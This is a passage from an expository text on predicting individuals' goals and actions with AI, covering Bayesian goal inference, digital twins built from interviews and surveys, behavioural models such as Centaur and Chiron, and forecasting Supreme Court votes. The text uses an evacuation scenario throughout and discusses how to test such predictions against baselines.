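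*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also uses the language model to choose what to infer. The language model proposes possible goals and beliefs and estimates the probabilities that link them to actions, and an ordinary Bayesian calculation combines the results. The program starts with a small model of the person. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another variable or looks further back in time. In one test story, a florist saw fresh roses before a monkey damaged them behind her back. The first model gave a probability of 0.50 that she still thought the roses were fresh. The program then added her goal and actions, since a florist who starts arranging the roses for a customer presumably thinks they are fresh.

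Averaged over five sets of such questions, AutoToM answered 80.9% correctly, while GPT-4o, the language model it uses, answered 63.4% correctly on its own. On MMToM-QA, a set with long descriptions of people's behaviour, the scores were 75.5% and 44.0%. Zhang and colleagues report that the program sometimes suggests irrelevant hypotheses, misjudges probabilities when several hypotheses are alike, or leaves out a variable that matters. Its stopping rule is also a weakness, because the program stops when the answer is certain enough, and a model that omits the true explanation can still produce a very certain answer.

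Language models used alone have a mixed record at inferring goals. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) gave four models a list of possible goals and some of the actions from a plan, in tasks such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. It compared the models with a simple program that counts *landmarks*, which are steps that every plan for a goal must include. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among the top-scoring goals.

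| Method | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | All seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% |

GPT-OSS's early lead is smaller than it looks, because with 10% of the actions it gave the top score to nearly five goals on average, against 1.3 for landmark counting. GPT-4o's results are the most worrying for a forecaster, because it was no more accurate with the whole plan than with a tenth of it. This suggests that it relied on which goals seemed plausible in general and made little use of the evidence. The models were also overconfident when they had seen few actions, and gave less weight to goals in the middle of the list. Qwen often returned no usable answer. The models had to give scores before writing any reasoning,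 so models that reason first might do better, as might newer ones. A town can easily check for these faults by shuffling the list of goals and by testing whether accuracy rises as the model sees more of a trip.

High scores on story questions call for similar caution. Psychologists call the ability to track what other people believe and want *theory of mind*, and many tests of it in language models are adapted from well-known tests for children. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports the criticism that such tests may have been in the models' training data. It also describes how models fail when a story is changed slightly. For example, they have trouble inferring that someone looking at a transparent bag can see what is in it. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) raises the related worry that deep-learning systems solve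 these tasks by using shortcuts.

A system can infer a person's goal correctly and still be wrong about their beliefs. Doering and colleagues trained a neural network to infer where a simulated pedestrian was going and which places he believed were closed. When they removed the part that inferred beliefs, the network's accuracy on destinations changed by less than one percentage point. The network was also poor at identifying false beliefs. A planning system's prediction of what Ana would do if she learned that the bridge was closing therefore needs a separate test.

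### Goals that are not on the list

Suppose Ana is going to fetch her dog from kennels next to the clinic. The system's list of goals contains only "leave" and "fetch father", so after two turns it gives "fetch father" a probability of 0.96. Her turns don't reveal the error, because a driver heading for the clinic would make the same ones.

She then drives past the clinic entrance and down a dead-end lane. Suppose this wastes six minutes under either of the listed goals. The action then has the same probability under each goal, about 0.05, so the posterior for "fetch father" stays at 0.96. Bayes' rule only compares the listed goals with each other, so the system should also record the probability it assigned to each action beforehand. A run of actions that were improbable under every goal suggests that the list is incomplete or the costs are wrong.

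A simple safeguard is to add a goal called "something else", with a prior of 0.05, under which every action at a two-way choice has a probability of 0.5. The probability of this goal is still 0.05 after Ana's two turns, but it rises to 0.36 when she passes the clinic and to 0.86 after one more equally surprising action. The system should then stop acting as if it knew her goal, although it still hasn't identified the dog. The message that her father is already on a bus would also be a test, provided she reads and believes it.

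A language model could suggest more goals for the list, but it may keep suggesting the obvious ones, since Molinaro and colleagues found that repeated runs of one model choose similar goals. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether models could fill in goals that a user had left out. They give the example of someone who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, meaning by credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately and overdraws the account. In their experiment, the models saw the user's plan and some of the goals, and had to name the rest. The best of the models with reported results, Qwen3.5-27B, found the exact set of missing goals in 56% of problems in one domain, but in only 15% in another. None of the models asked the user a question unless the prompt told it to. When the researchers told the models to ask questions and had another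 language model answer in the user's place, results improved greatly in some domains. This suggests that the planning system should ask Ana where she is going, if she can answer safely.

### Goals that people hide or display

Suppose Ana has heard that wardens are turning back cars bound for the clinic. She takes the road out of town at two crossings, passes the wardens and then doubles back. If each crossing delays her by four minutes, she has lowered the system's probability for "fetch father" from 0.3 to below 0.01 with eight minutes of delay. Two turns back towards the clinic only return it to 0.3.

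While the disguise works, her behaviour shows no sign of it, because she does exactly what an ordinary evacuee would do. Afterwards, the trip looks much longer than her destination required, but that doesn't prove deceit, since people who plan only a few steps ahead also double back. The methods above mostly assume that people aren't hiding their goals. Doering and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial routes would break the link between what people intend and what they do. In one test by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, with 20 possible attacks on computer servers, their algorithm's top guess was right 87% of the time halfway through an attack. But the simulated attackers weren't trying to conceal anything, so the result is little evidence of how well the algorithm would work on attackers who are.

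People may also act deliberately to make a goal obvious. Suppose Ana wants the wardens to see that she is coming for a patient, so that they hold the gate open. She takes a street that is three minutes slower but leads only to the clinic. If the street would add ten minutes to a trip out of town, taking it is about 27 times as probable under "fetch father" as under "leave", so the system infers her goal correctly. But a method that fits weights to her route without accounting for her audience will wrongly infer that she dislikes the faster street or chooses carelessly. One sign of this mistake is that her routes get longer when she knows someone is watching. The opposite mistake is to expect everyone to signal, because the system would then treat a driver who takes the fastest street to the clinic as less likely to be going there.

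## Predicting a known individual from their records

Goal inference can't start until Ana starts moving, and by then the system has little time to message her or send a bus for her father. Records from before the fire might let it predict what she will do sooner. Ana may have answered a town survey, taken part in an evacuation drill or given an interview about her family. One way to use such records is to build a *digital twin*, a language model set up with one real person's records to answer or act as that person would. Another is to train a model on the choices or answers of thousands of other people, then give it hers.

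### Interviews and questionnaires

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built digital twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours. It asked 99 scripted questions, beginning with the story of the person's life, and added about 80 follow-up questions of its own. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five games for money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

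To predict a participant's answers, the researchers put the interview transcript into a language model's prompt, told the model to imitate that person, and asked it at most four questions at a time. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and compares interviews with other kinds of records. When the records included questionnaire answers, the researchers first removed the answers the model had to predict.

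| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers correct | Correlation with personality scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | – |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | – |
| Demographics, such as age and race | 60.4% | 0.73 |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 |
| Questionnaires | 69.3% | 0.82 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 |
| Interview and questionnaires | 72.8% | 0.86 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 |

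On the survey, a twin built only from demographics did barely better than a program that gave everyone the most common answer. An interview and a questionnaire each added about nine points. Using both worked better than using either alone, partly because interviews helped more with questions about work, religion and well-being, while questionnaires helped more with attitudes.

The first version of the study reported a score of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this is the twins' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later, not the share of answers the twins got right. On that scale, the interview twins in the latest version score about 87%, but predicting the most common answer for everyone scores about 75%.

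A twin could also do well because the interview already contained the answers. Park and colleagues dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview script. By the researchers' estimate, the transcripts of the two-hour interviews still contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. A town that wants to predict what Ana will do should use such information. If she tells the interviewer that she visits her father in the clinic every evening, the system should take that into account. But the overlap suggests that an interview about her career would help much less.

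The interview may not have to be long. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A real 25-minute interview might do somewhat worse, because a random fifth of a long conversation touches on more topics than a short one.

The town does not always need a digital twin. A standard statistical program trained on other participants' answers to the same questions got 72.6% right using demographics and survey answers, about the same as the best twin. A smaller language model trained on other participants' records and answers reached 75.2%. The twin is more useful when nobody has answered the question before, as with "Would you drive back for your father if the bridge were about to close?" Three of the researchers have since founded a company that sells this kind of simulation, so independent tests on new questions would be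 especially valuable.

### Twins that are too much alike

A set of twins can predict most people correctly and still produce a bad forecast for the town. Suppose each of the 60 people with relatives in the clinic has a 0.24 probability of driving there, as in the noisy-rational forecast. Each person probably won't drive, so if every twin outputs only the most likely outcome, the system will forecast no cars, when the expected number is about 15. The town can avoid this by having each twin output a probability and adding up the probabilities.

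But this won't help if the probabilities are too similar. Park and colleagues found that the survey answers of demographic twins were only 70% as spread out as those of the participants. Adding interviews and questionnaires raised this to 87%. The twins also exaggerated how far one opinion predicts another. The average correlation between two survey answers was 0.12 among the participants, 0.36 among demographic twins and 0.21 among the twins with the richest records. A system that relied on such twins would be too quick to infer from Ana's distrust of the government that she'll ignore an evacuation order.

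For 200 participants, the researchers also asked the model to answer with no information about the person. The demographic twins agreed with this generic respondent on 75% of answers, but with the person they were supposed to imitate on only 61%. Twins given interviews and questionnaires agreed with the generic respondent on 64% and with the right person on 73%. Rich records therefore make a twin more like its original, although they don't remove the flattening.

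### Centaur and learning from choices

Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a model called Centaur on people's choices rather than on what people say about themselves in interviews. According to Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Binz's team started with Llama-3.1-70B, a language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, or *parameters*. They trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments.

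Each of Centaur's training texts describes one person's whole session in words. In one experiment, people learned by trial and error which of two categories a shape belonged to. The text gives the instructions, then lists each shape the person saw, the key they pressed and the correct answer. Centaur learns to predict only the key presses. To test it, researchers give it a new person's session so far and ask for the next choice, so it can adapt to that person's earlier choices. It predicted new participants' choices better than cognitive models designed for the particular tasks, and it transferred to some tasks that weren't in its training data.

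Binz and colleagues called their 2025 paper "A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition", and critics dispute the word "capture". Xie and Zhu, and separately Liu and Ding, found that the paper's model, Centaur, kept most of its accuracy when they removed the task instructions or left it with little more than a list of past choices. This suggests that it relies on patterns in the choices without representing the task. For example, if Ana took the hill road in five drills running, a model could predict from those choices alone that she'll take it again, but it would make the same prediction if the road were on fire.

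Oh and Gobet tested this objection on about 30 experiments, compared with four in each of the earlier critiques, using their own smaller models rather than Centaur. They kept the layout of each session but replaced what the person saw, and the results of each choice, with placeholders. If the models needed only the past choices, this should have had little effect. It removed 75.7% of the information the models had learned and left them predicting worse than chance. Shuffling the order of the trials also made a difference in an experiment where earlier responses determined what came next, but not in one where the trials were independent. The models had therefore learned to use the content of a task. The drop below chance may overstate how much they used it, because prompts full of placeholders look unlike anything they had trained on.

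A model that uses the content of a task may still not think about it as a person does. Oh and Gobet themselves conclude that such models aren't theories of cognition, because they specify no mechanism that produces a choice. They see the models as a way to estimate a *noise ceiling*, the best score a predictor could reach given that people don't repeat their own answers exactly. They also describe a rival, GeCCo, in which a language model writes a cognitive model as a short program that researchers can read. These programs matched or beat Centaur, so it is hard to argue that Centaur's accuracy comes from having found the real mechanism.

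### Small models and new tasks

Predicting behaviour in familiar experiments requires far fewer than Centaur's 70 billion parameters. Oh and Gobet trained 14 models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on the same data. They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice a person made, so lower is better. Their reproduction of Centaur scored 0.524, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.59. A model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.731 before training on human choices and 0.528 afterwards. When they allowed training to adjust more of the model, it matched Centaur at less than a hundredth of the size.

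Size mattered much more for unfamiliar experiments:

| Test | Best of eight main models | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.509 | 0.537 |
| 18 new experiments | 0.788 | 1.033 |

On the new experiments, which are the more relevant test for the town, only three of the 14 trained models beat a 14-billion-parameter model with no special training on human choices. A small model trained on many drills could predict the next drill cheaply, but the town shouldn't assume it will work in the first real evacuation.

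### Chiron's trait scores

In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) adapted the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to score a person's psychological traits, predict her answers, and imitate groups of people in experiments. They trained and tested the resulting model, Chiron, on records that include questionnaires, essays, blogs and social-media posts.

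When researchers ask an ordinary language model to rate someone's traits, it tends to give flattering scores that are too close together. Chiron has a separate *measurement head*, a small component that calculates scores from the model's internal state without generating any text. Once the model has read Ana's records, its internal state is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. The head subtracts the average arrow for other people, leaving a new arrow that represents how Ana differs from them. For each of 109 traits and other characteristics, such as conscientiousness or anxiety, the head has learned another arrow, and it compares the two:

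score = a·cos(θ) + b

Here θ is the angle between the arrows, and a and b are numbers learned for each trait. If Ana's arrow is at 60° to the one for conscientiousness, the cosine is 0.5. With a = 1.2 and b = 0.1, her score is 0.7 on a scale from about −1 to 1.

The head was trained partly on data from people who had both written something and filled in a questionnaire about themselves. Most of the 109 traits had no such data, so Ye and colleagues added artificial questionnaires and 15,250 stories written by a language model. They had a language model judge which of two stories showed more of a trait, and calculated scores from many such comparisons. For some traits, the head has therefore learned largely from a language model's judgments of how the trait appears in writing.

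Across five sets of real writing, Chiron's scores had an average correlation of 0.39 with people's own reports, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for three leading general-purpose models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash). A correlation of 0.39 still accounts for only about 15% of the variation between people. Chiron's personality scores were 57% as spread out as people's own, compared with about 40% for the general-purpose models, so all four models make people look more alike than they are.

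### Chiron's predictions of withheld answers

Ye and colleagues trained Chiron by showing it some of a person's answers and having it predict the others. Blogs don't come with questionnaire answers, so a language model first picked out statements about each blogger's habits and interests. The researchers withheld a quarter of these statements and turned them into questions with four options. They tested Chiron on 4,767 new cases from 29 domains, mostly different questionnaires. It got 50.4% of answers right on average, while the three general-purpose models got between 39.3% and 41.8%.

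Random guessing would score 25% on the blog questions, where Chiron scored 88.7% and the general-purpose models scored 64% to 68%. On a questionnaire that asks people to rate jobs from 1 to 5, random guessing would score 20%, while Chiron scored 46.4% and GPT-6 Sol scored 45.6%. A harder baseline to beat is giving everyone the most common answer to each question. The published results compare Chiron only with other language models, not with this baseline, so they leave open how much of its 50.4% score comes from knowing the individual. In 25 of the 29 domains, Chiron had trained on other people's answers to the same questionnaires or on similar writing, so it could have learned which answers were common. The general-purpose models received no such training.

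The results on less familiar questionnaires suggest that this training matters a lot:

| Chiron's earlier training | Chiron | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to predict answers in this domain (25 domains) | 52.2% | 42.5% |
| Trained only to score traits from this questionnaire (3) | 40.7% | 38.1% |
| No training on this questionnaire (1) | 34.3% | 34.0% |

Chiron's lead shrinks from nearly ten points to almost nothing. One questionnaire with 200 respondents is not conclusive, but it is the closest test here to asking residents about something new. All the models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have lowered the general-purpose models' scores.

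Even in the familiar domains, a few unusual tasks strongly affect the average. More than a third of Chiron's total lead over GPT-6 Sol comes from three domains: the blog questions, posts labelled for low self-esteem, and tweets labelled with the writer's mental-health condition. Matching a label to a piece of writing is quite different from predicting what the writer will do. In the blog questions, Chiron might also have learned how the language model that wrote them tends to phrase a correct option.

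### Synthetic cohorts

Chiron's third task is to predict how groups answer. Published experiments usually give averages and measures of spread, but not each participant's answers. Ye and colleagues therefore constructed *synthetic cohorts*, groups of invented respondents whose combined statistics match those of the real participants. They started with answers from several language models and changed as few as they could until the statistics matched. They then trained Chiron on many different answers to the same question, which taught it to reproduce the variety in a group.

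This variety matters when a town compares two evacuation messages. Researchers often measure an effect with *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of the spread within the groups. Suppose a new message raises residents' average willingness to leave from 3.0 to 3.5 on a five-point scale. If the standard deviation is 1, d is 0.5. A model that predicts both averages correctly but underestimates the standard deviation as 0.25 will produce a d of 2, and the town will expect far too much from the new message.

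Language models make this mistake. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, demographic twins exaggerated effects by a median factor of 8.2, and even the twins with the richest records exaggerated them by a factor of 4.9. Chiron's average error in d on new experiments was 0.22, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for the general-purpose models. The language model Chiron was built from had an error of 0.80, also lower than the general-purpose models' errors. This supports Ye and colleagues' view that training a model to be a helpful assistant makes its simulated people more alike.

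Chiron reports fewer false effects than the other models, but it also misses more real ones. It correctly found no significant effect in 14 comparisons where the human data showed none, compared with two to five for the other models, and it detected only 20 of the real effects, compared with their 29 to 31. Its synthetic respondents also don't correspond to real people, so they might help the town estimate how many residents will respond to a message, but not whether Ana will be one of them.

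### From answers to actions

Almost all of these results concern answers to questions or key presses in experiments. The games in the study by Park and colleagues come closer to real action because the participants' choices affected how much money they received. In one of them, a player decides how much of a sum to give to someone else. The researchers put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average error of each prediction:

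| Basis of the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 |
| Interview and questionnaires | 0.29 |
| Average choice for everyone | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 0.27 |
| The person's own choices two weeks later | 0.21 |

The same records that added 12 points on the survey didn't help here. The twins leaned too far towards whatever would earn them the most money. Training a model on other participants' choices reduced the error to 0.24, but it did so by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone.

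Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal a person's values without showing how she acts on them when money or her reputation is at stake. Ana might sincerely tell an interviewer in spring that she would obey an evacuation order, and then disobey one during a fire. If the twins' bias towards self-interest carried over to a fire, they would also underestimate how many people go back for their relatives. There is little direct evidence for either possibility, because paid games are very different from an evacuation, and neither Centaur's experiments nor Chiron's questionnaires test predictions of what a particular person later did in ordinary life.

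Records of behaviour may be a better basis for such predictions. In earlier work the researchers cite, a model used a record of someone's everyday computer use, collected with their consent, to predict what they did later. For the town, the nearest equivalent is a record of what Ana did in drills and after earlier warnings. Keeping such a record is more intrusive than a survey, so residents should be able to refuse. Participants in the interview study could withdraw their data even after finishing.

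The system can use a forecast from Ana's records as the prior for goal inference, then update it as she acts. If her twin gives a probability of 0.6 that she'll fetch her father, one turn towards the clinic raises it to 0.92. If the twin is badly wrong and gives 0.1, the first turn raises it only to 0.45, but a second raises it to 0.86. The records matter most before she sets off, when the system has no other evidence and still has time to offer her father a seat on a bus.

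## Testing a prediction about one person

Before the town relies on Ana's digital twin, it should test whether the twin predicts her actions better than a simple guess does. If most residents obey evacuation orders, a twin that always predicts obedience will usually be right, even if it doesn't use their records.

### Baselines and the noise ceiling

In a fair test, the system sees Ana's behaviour up to some date and forecasts what she did after it. Hiding a random fifth of her records is easier, but it leaks information. If she filled in a survey on a day when smoke drifted over the town, the answers the system saw would reveal her mood when she gave the hidden ones. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) separates his data by date when he predicts US Supreme Court votes, because cases from the same year share that year's politics.

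The twin then has to predict more accurately than two guesses that require no model of Ana: the most common answer among residents and her own past habit. If she left promptly in all four drills, the guess from habit is that she will do so again, and the town learns nothing new from a twin that makes the same forecast.

No forecast will always be right, because Ana doesn't always agree with herself. To estimate the noise ceiling, the town asks her the same questions again a few weeks later. Suppose she matches 80% of her own earlier answers, her twin matches 68%, and the most common answer matches 64%. The twin's *relative accuracy*, its score divided by hers, is 68/80, or 85%, but the most common answer already gets 64/80, or 80%. A more informative measure is the share of the available improvement that the twin achieves:

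(twin − common answer) / (ceiling − common answer) = (68 − 64) / (80 − 64) = 0.25

Ana's twin achieved only a quarter of the available improvement. Even that could be luck if the test was short, since its lead on 100 questions is only four answers. By the same measure, the interview twins in the latest version of Park and colleagues' study achieved half of the available improvement on the General Social Survey, although their relative accuracy was about the same as her twin's.

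Retesting can also set the ceiling too low. Suppose each question has two possible answers and Ana gives her usual one 89% of the time, independently on each occasion. Her answers on two occasions will match about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²), but a predictor that always chose her usual answer would be right 89% of the time. Against a ceiling of 89%, the twin has gained only four of the 25 available points.

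### Scoring probabilities

Counting right and wrong answers wastes information when a system gives probabilities. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose the system twice gives a probability of 0.7 that Ana will drive to the clinic:

She drives there: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

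She doesn't: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

The average is 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 the system would have scored by saying 0.5 both times.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, events it gives a probability of 0.7 happen about 70% of the time. Ana has been through too few drills to check this on her alone, so the town has to pool forecasts for many residents. It should also check that the forecasts distinguish between residents. Suppose 15 of the 60 people with relatives in the clinic drive there. A system that gave all 60 a probability of 0.25 would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.19, but it wouldn't help the town decide whom to call. Another system gives ten people a probability of 0.8 and the other 50 a probability of 0.14. If eight of the ten and seven of the 50 drive to the clinic, this system is also calibrated, but it has a better Brier score, 0.13, and the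 town knows which ten people to call first.

### Audits of digital twins

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins on new questions. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. An earlier test of these twins had reported a relative accuracy of 88% but hadn't compared them with twins built from demographics alone. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation, and 1,784 did. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance and asked each person's twin the same questions.

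They measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. If Ana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. They also measured the correlation across people, which is high when people who gave higher answers have twins that also gave higher answers.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
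|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Language model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Language model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Language model with all the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Hundreds of answers about a person therefore added almost nothing to accuracy beyond what demographics provided, but they did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with an example of two people who rate themselves 2 and 4 out of 7. If both twins answer 3, each is off by one point. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still off by one point, but they now put the two people in the right order. Such an ordering would help the town decide whom to call first, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

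Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. Switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't solve the problem, and the highest correlation from any set-up was 0.23. Twins built on Centaur, the model trained on choices from psychology experiments, did worse than those built on GPT-4.1.

Peng and colleagues identify five distortions in the twins' answers:

- **Too little individuality.** On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers were less spread out than people's. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the person it was imitating.
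- **Stereotyping.** The twins' answers were closer still to those of twins built only from demographics.
- **Unequal representation.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- **Ideological bias.** Twins were more trusting of other people than their originals were, and more accepting of hiring algorithms.
- **Too much rationality.** Twins tended to know the right answer to factual questions and to choose more strategically than people did.

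The last distortion could be dangerous in a fire, because the town would underestimate how many residents don't know when the bridge will close if it relied on twins that have this information.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several other models on the original Twin-2K-500 questions. Accuracy was between 68% and 72%, but correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance. The twins matched people much better when Zhang and Ma compared each person's pattern of answers across questions with the twin's pattern. This is a weaker test of whether a twin captures the individual, because almost everyone gives some of the same answers, so a generic respondent would match much of the pattern too. Peng and colleagues point out that the high correlations in Park and colleagues' study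 were of this kind.

Zhang and Ma also found signs that the twins were too rational. In a scenario where about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, twins built on five of the models refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. A town that used such twins could greatly overestimate how many people would follow its advice. In a separate test on answers collected during the COVID-19 pandemic, telling the models the date and the recent news didn't reliably improve their predictions. A twin might therefore fail to reflect changes in Ana's views since her interview.

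Average error can hide a failure to predict unusual people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) gave four language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked the models to fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. GPT-4's scores for openness, on a scale from 1 to 5, were off by 0.50 on average, while scores drawn at random from the general population were off by 0.68. But GPT-4 was off by 0.58 when it saw no posts, and Gemma, a smaller model, did slightly better without the posts than with them.

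When Di Cursi and colleagues grouped people by their real scores, GPT-4's average error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter and 1.1 for the least open. Half the participants scored 4.25 or higher, so a model that rates everyone as fairly open will do well on average but badly on people who aren't. The random baseline is also easy to beat, because if scores follow a bell curve, guessing the average for everyone produces about 30% less error than drawing scores at random. GPT-4 and the three small models tested are well behind today's best models, so the exact errors matter less than the method. The town should likewise report errors separately for residents who have ignored earlier warnings, since a forecast that is accurate only for people who usually comply will miss those most likely to need help.

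### Forecasting a justice's vote

Unlike answers to a questionnaire, votes on the US Supreme Court have serious consequences. Nine named officials cast them dozens of times a year, usually to *affirm* or *reverse* a lower court's decision.

Stiglitz describes a contest over the Court's 2002 term between 83 legal experts and a program that used six facts about each case. Both predicted about two-thirds of the individual votes correctly, but the program got 75% of the case outcomes right and the experts 59%. A program from 2017, tested on cases from 1816 to 2015, predicted 72% of votes and 70% of outcomes correctly. Another early program predicted 83% of votes correctly, but *DRAssist* (2025) explains that it was given the other eight justices' votes in the same case, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

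Stiglitz's own model, like Centaur, is a version of the language model Llama 3.1. He trained it on cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms. It reads information drawn from the lower court's decision, the written arguments and the transcript of the hearing. Stiglitz left out press commentary and the date of the ruling, because a long delay can reveal that the justices are divided. He then tested the model on the 2024 term:

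| Forecaster | Votes correct | Case outcomes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| 2017 program, using only facts known at the hearing | 68% | 73% |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| People on FantasySCOTUS, a prediction website | 81% | 76% |

"Always reverse" does well because the Court chooses its own cases and tends to pick ones it thinks the lower court got wrong. The 2017 program couldn't beat that rule on case outcomes without information available only after the hearing. Stiglitz's model beat it by 82% to 73%, but that is a difference of only five cases out of the term's 56. FantasySCOTUS users predicted individual votes best, though they could follow the news and change their forecasts until shortly before each ruling. The site's founder writes on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, that the Court has become more predictable because fewer votes are in doubt,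 so scores from different decades aren't directly comparable.

The model's Brier score for votes was 0.17. Stiglitz compares this with 0.35 for a forecaster who always predicts a vote to reverse with certainty. A fairer comparison is with a forecaster who always gives a vote to reverse a probability of 0.65 and would score about 0.23. The model's probabilities were also fairly well calibrated, with an average error of about six percentage points.

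Stiglitz gives separate results for each justice, from which one can work out roughly how well "always reverse" would have done:

| Justice | Stiglitz's model | Always "reverse" (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor | 86% | 69% |
| Jackson | 86% | 72% |
| Roberts | 77% | 74% |
| Kavanaugh | 74% | 74% |
| Kagan | 71% | 65% |
| Barrett | 70% | 66% |
| Gorsuch | 70% | 55% |
| Thomas | 70% | 59% |
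| Alito | 67% | 56% |

The model scores lowest for Justice Alito, but it beats the simple baseline rule by 11 points for him. It does no better than that rule for Justice Kavanaugh, whose score is higher only because he votes to reverse so often. With about 55 votes per justice, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

### When the model may already know the answer

A language model asked to "predict" an old ruling may have been trained on text about it. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, gave ten models the facts of 110 Supreme Court cases and the main legal question in each, without saying which justice's answer to predict. The models' answers matched the Court's rulings 91% of the time, although every case had at least one dissent. That is suspiciously high, given that Stiglitz's model scored only 82% on a term that included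 many unanimous rulings. The models had probably memorized some of the outcomes or picked up hints in the summaries of the facts.

This doesn't inflate the study's main result, because each case appears twice, once with a justice from the majority and once with a dissenter. A model that always names the winning side therefore scores exactly 50%. Zheng and colleagues then gave the models a profile of the justice's legal philosophy, based on earlier opinions, but withheld the justice's name. Average accuracy rose to 62%, and the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71%, so the profiles did contain information about individuals. But even with a profile, the models were right about only 41% of the dissenters and usually put them on the winning side.

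Another safeguard is to use cases decided after the models were trained. Stillwell and Harrington (2026, *Predicting the Court*) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the 2025 term, which began after all four models had come out. They conclude that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's usual ideological line-up, and the models forecast too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

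An informal test in Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* shows how large this error can be. Given the written arguments from the 2024 term, an unnamed model predicted that 42% of cases would split 6–3 and 21% would be unanimous. The actual figures were 15% split 6–3 and 42% unanimous. The error resembles the stereotyping in digital twins, with a justice's political camp in place of a resident's demographics.

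Publishing forecasts before the ruling is the most convincing protection against a model remembering the outcome. In an experiment in the National Law Review, three legal AI products predicted how the Court would decide *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police access to phone-location records. All three predicted a win for Chatrie, two of them by 5–4 and one by 7–2. The Court later ruled 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search, although press reports of the hearing had suggested that the government would win (Feldman, 2026, *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*). The products couldn't have remembered the ruling, but one case is weak evidence of skill.

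### Which acts are predictable

Justices are easier to forecast than most people because they repeatedly make similar decisions, follow fairly stable principles, and leave a detailed public record. Even so, some of their decisions are much more predictable than others. Stiglitz's model predicted 86% of votes correctly in cases that split 6–3, where the justices often divide along familiar ideological lines, but only 66% in cases that split 7–2.

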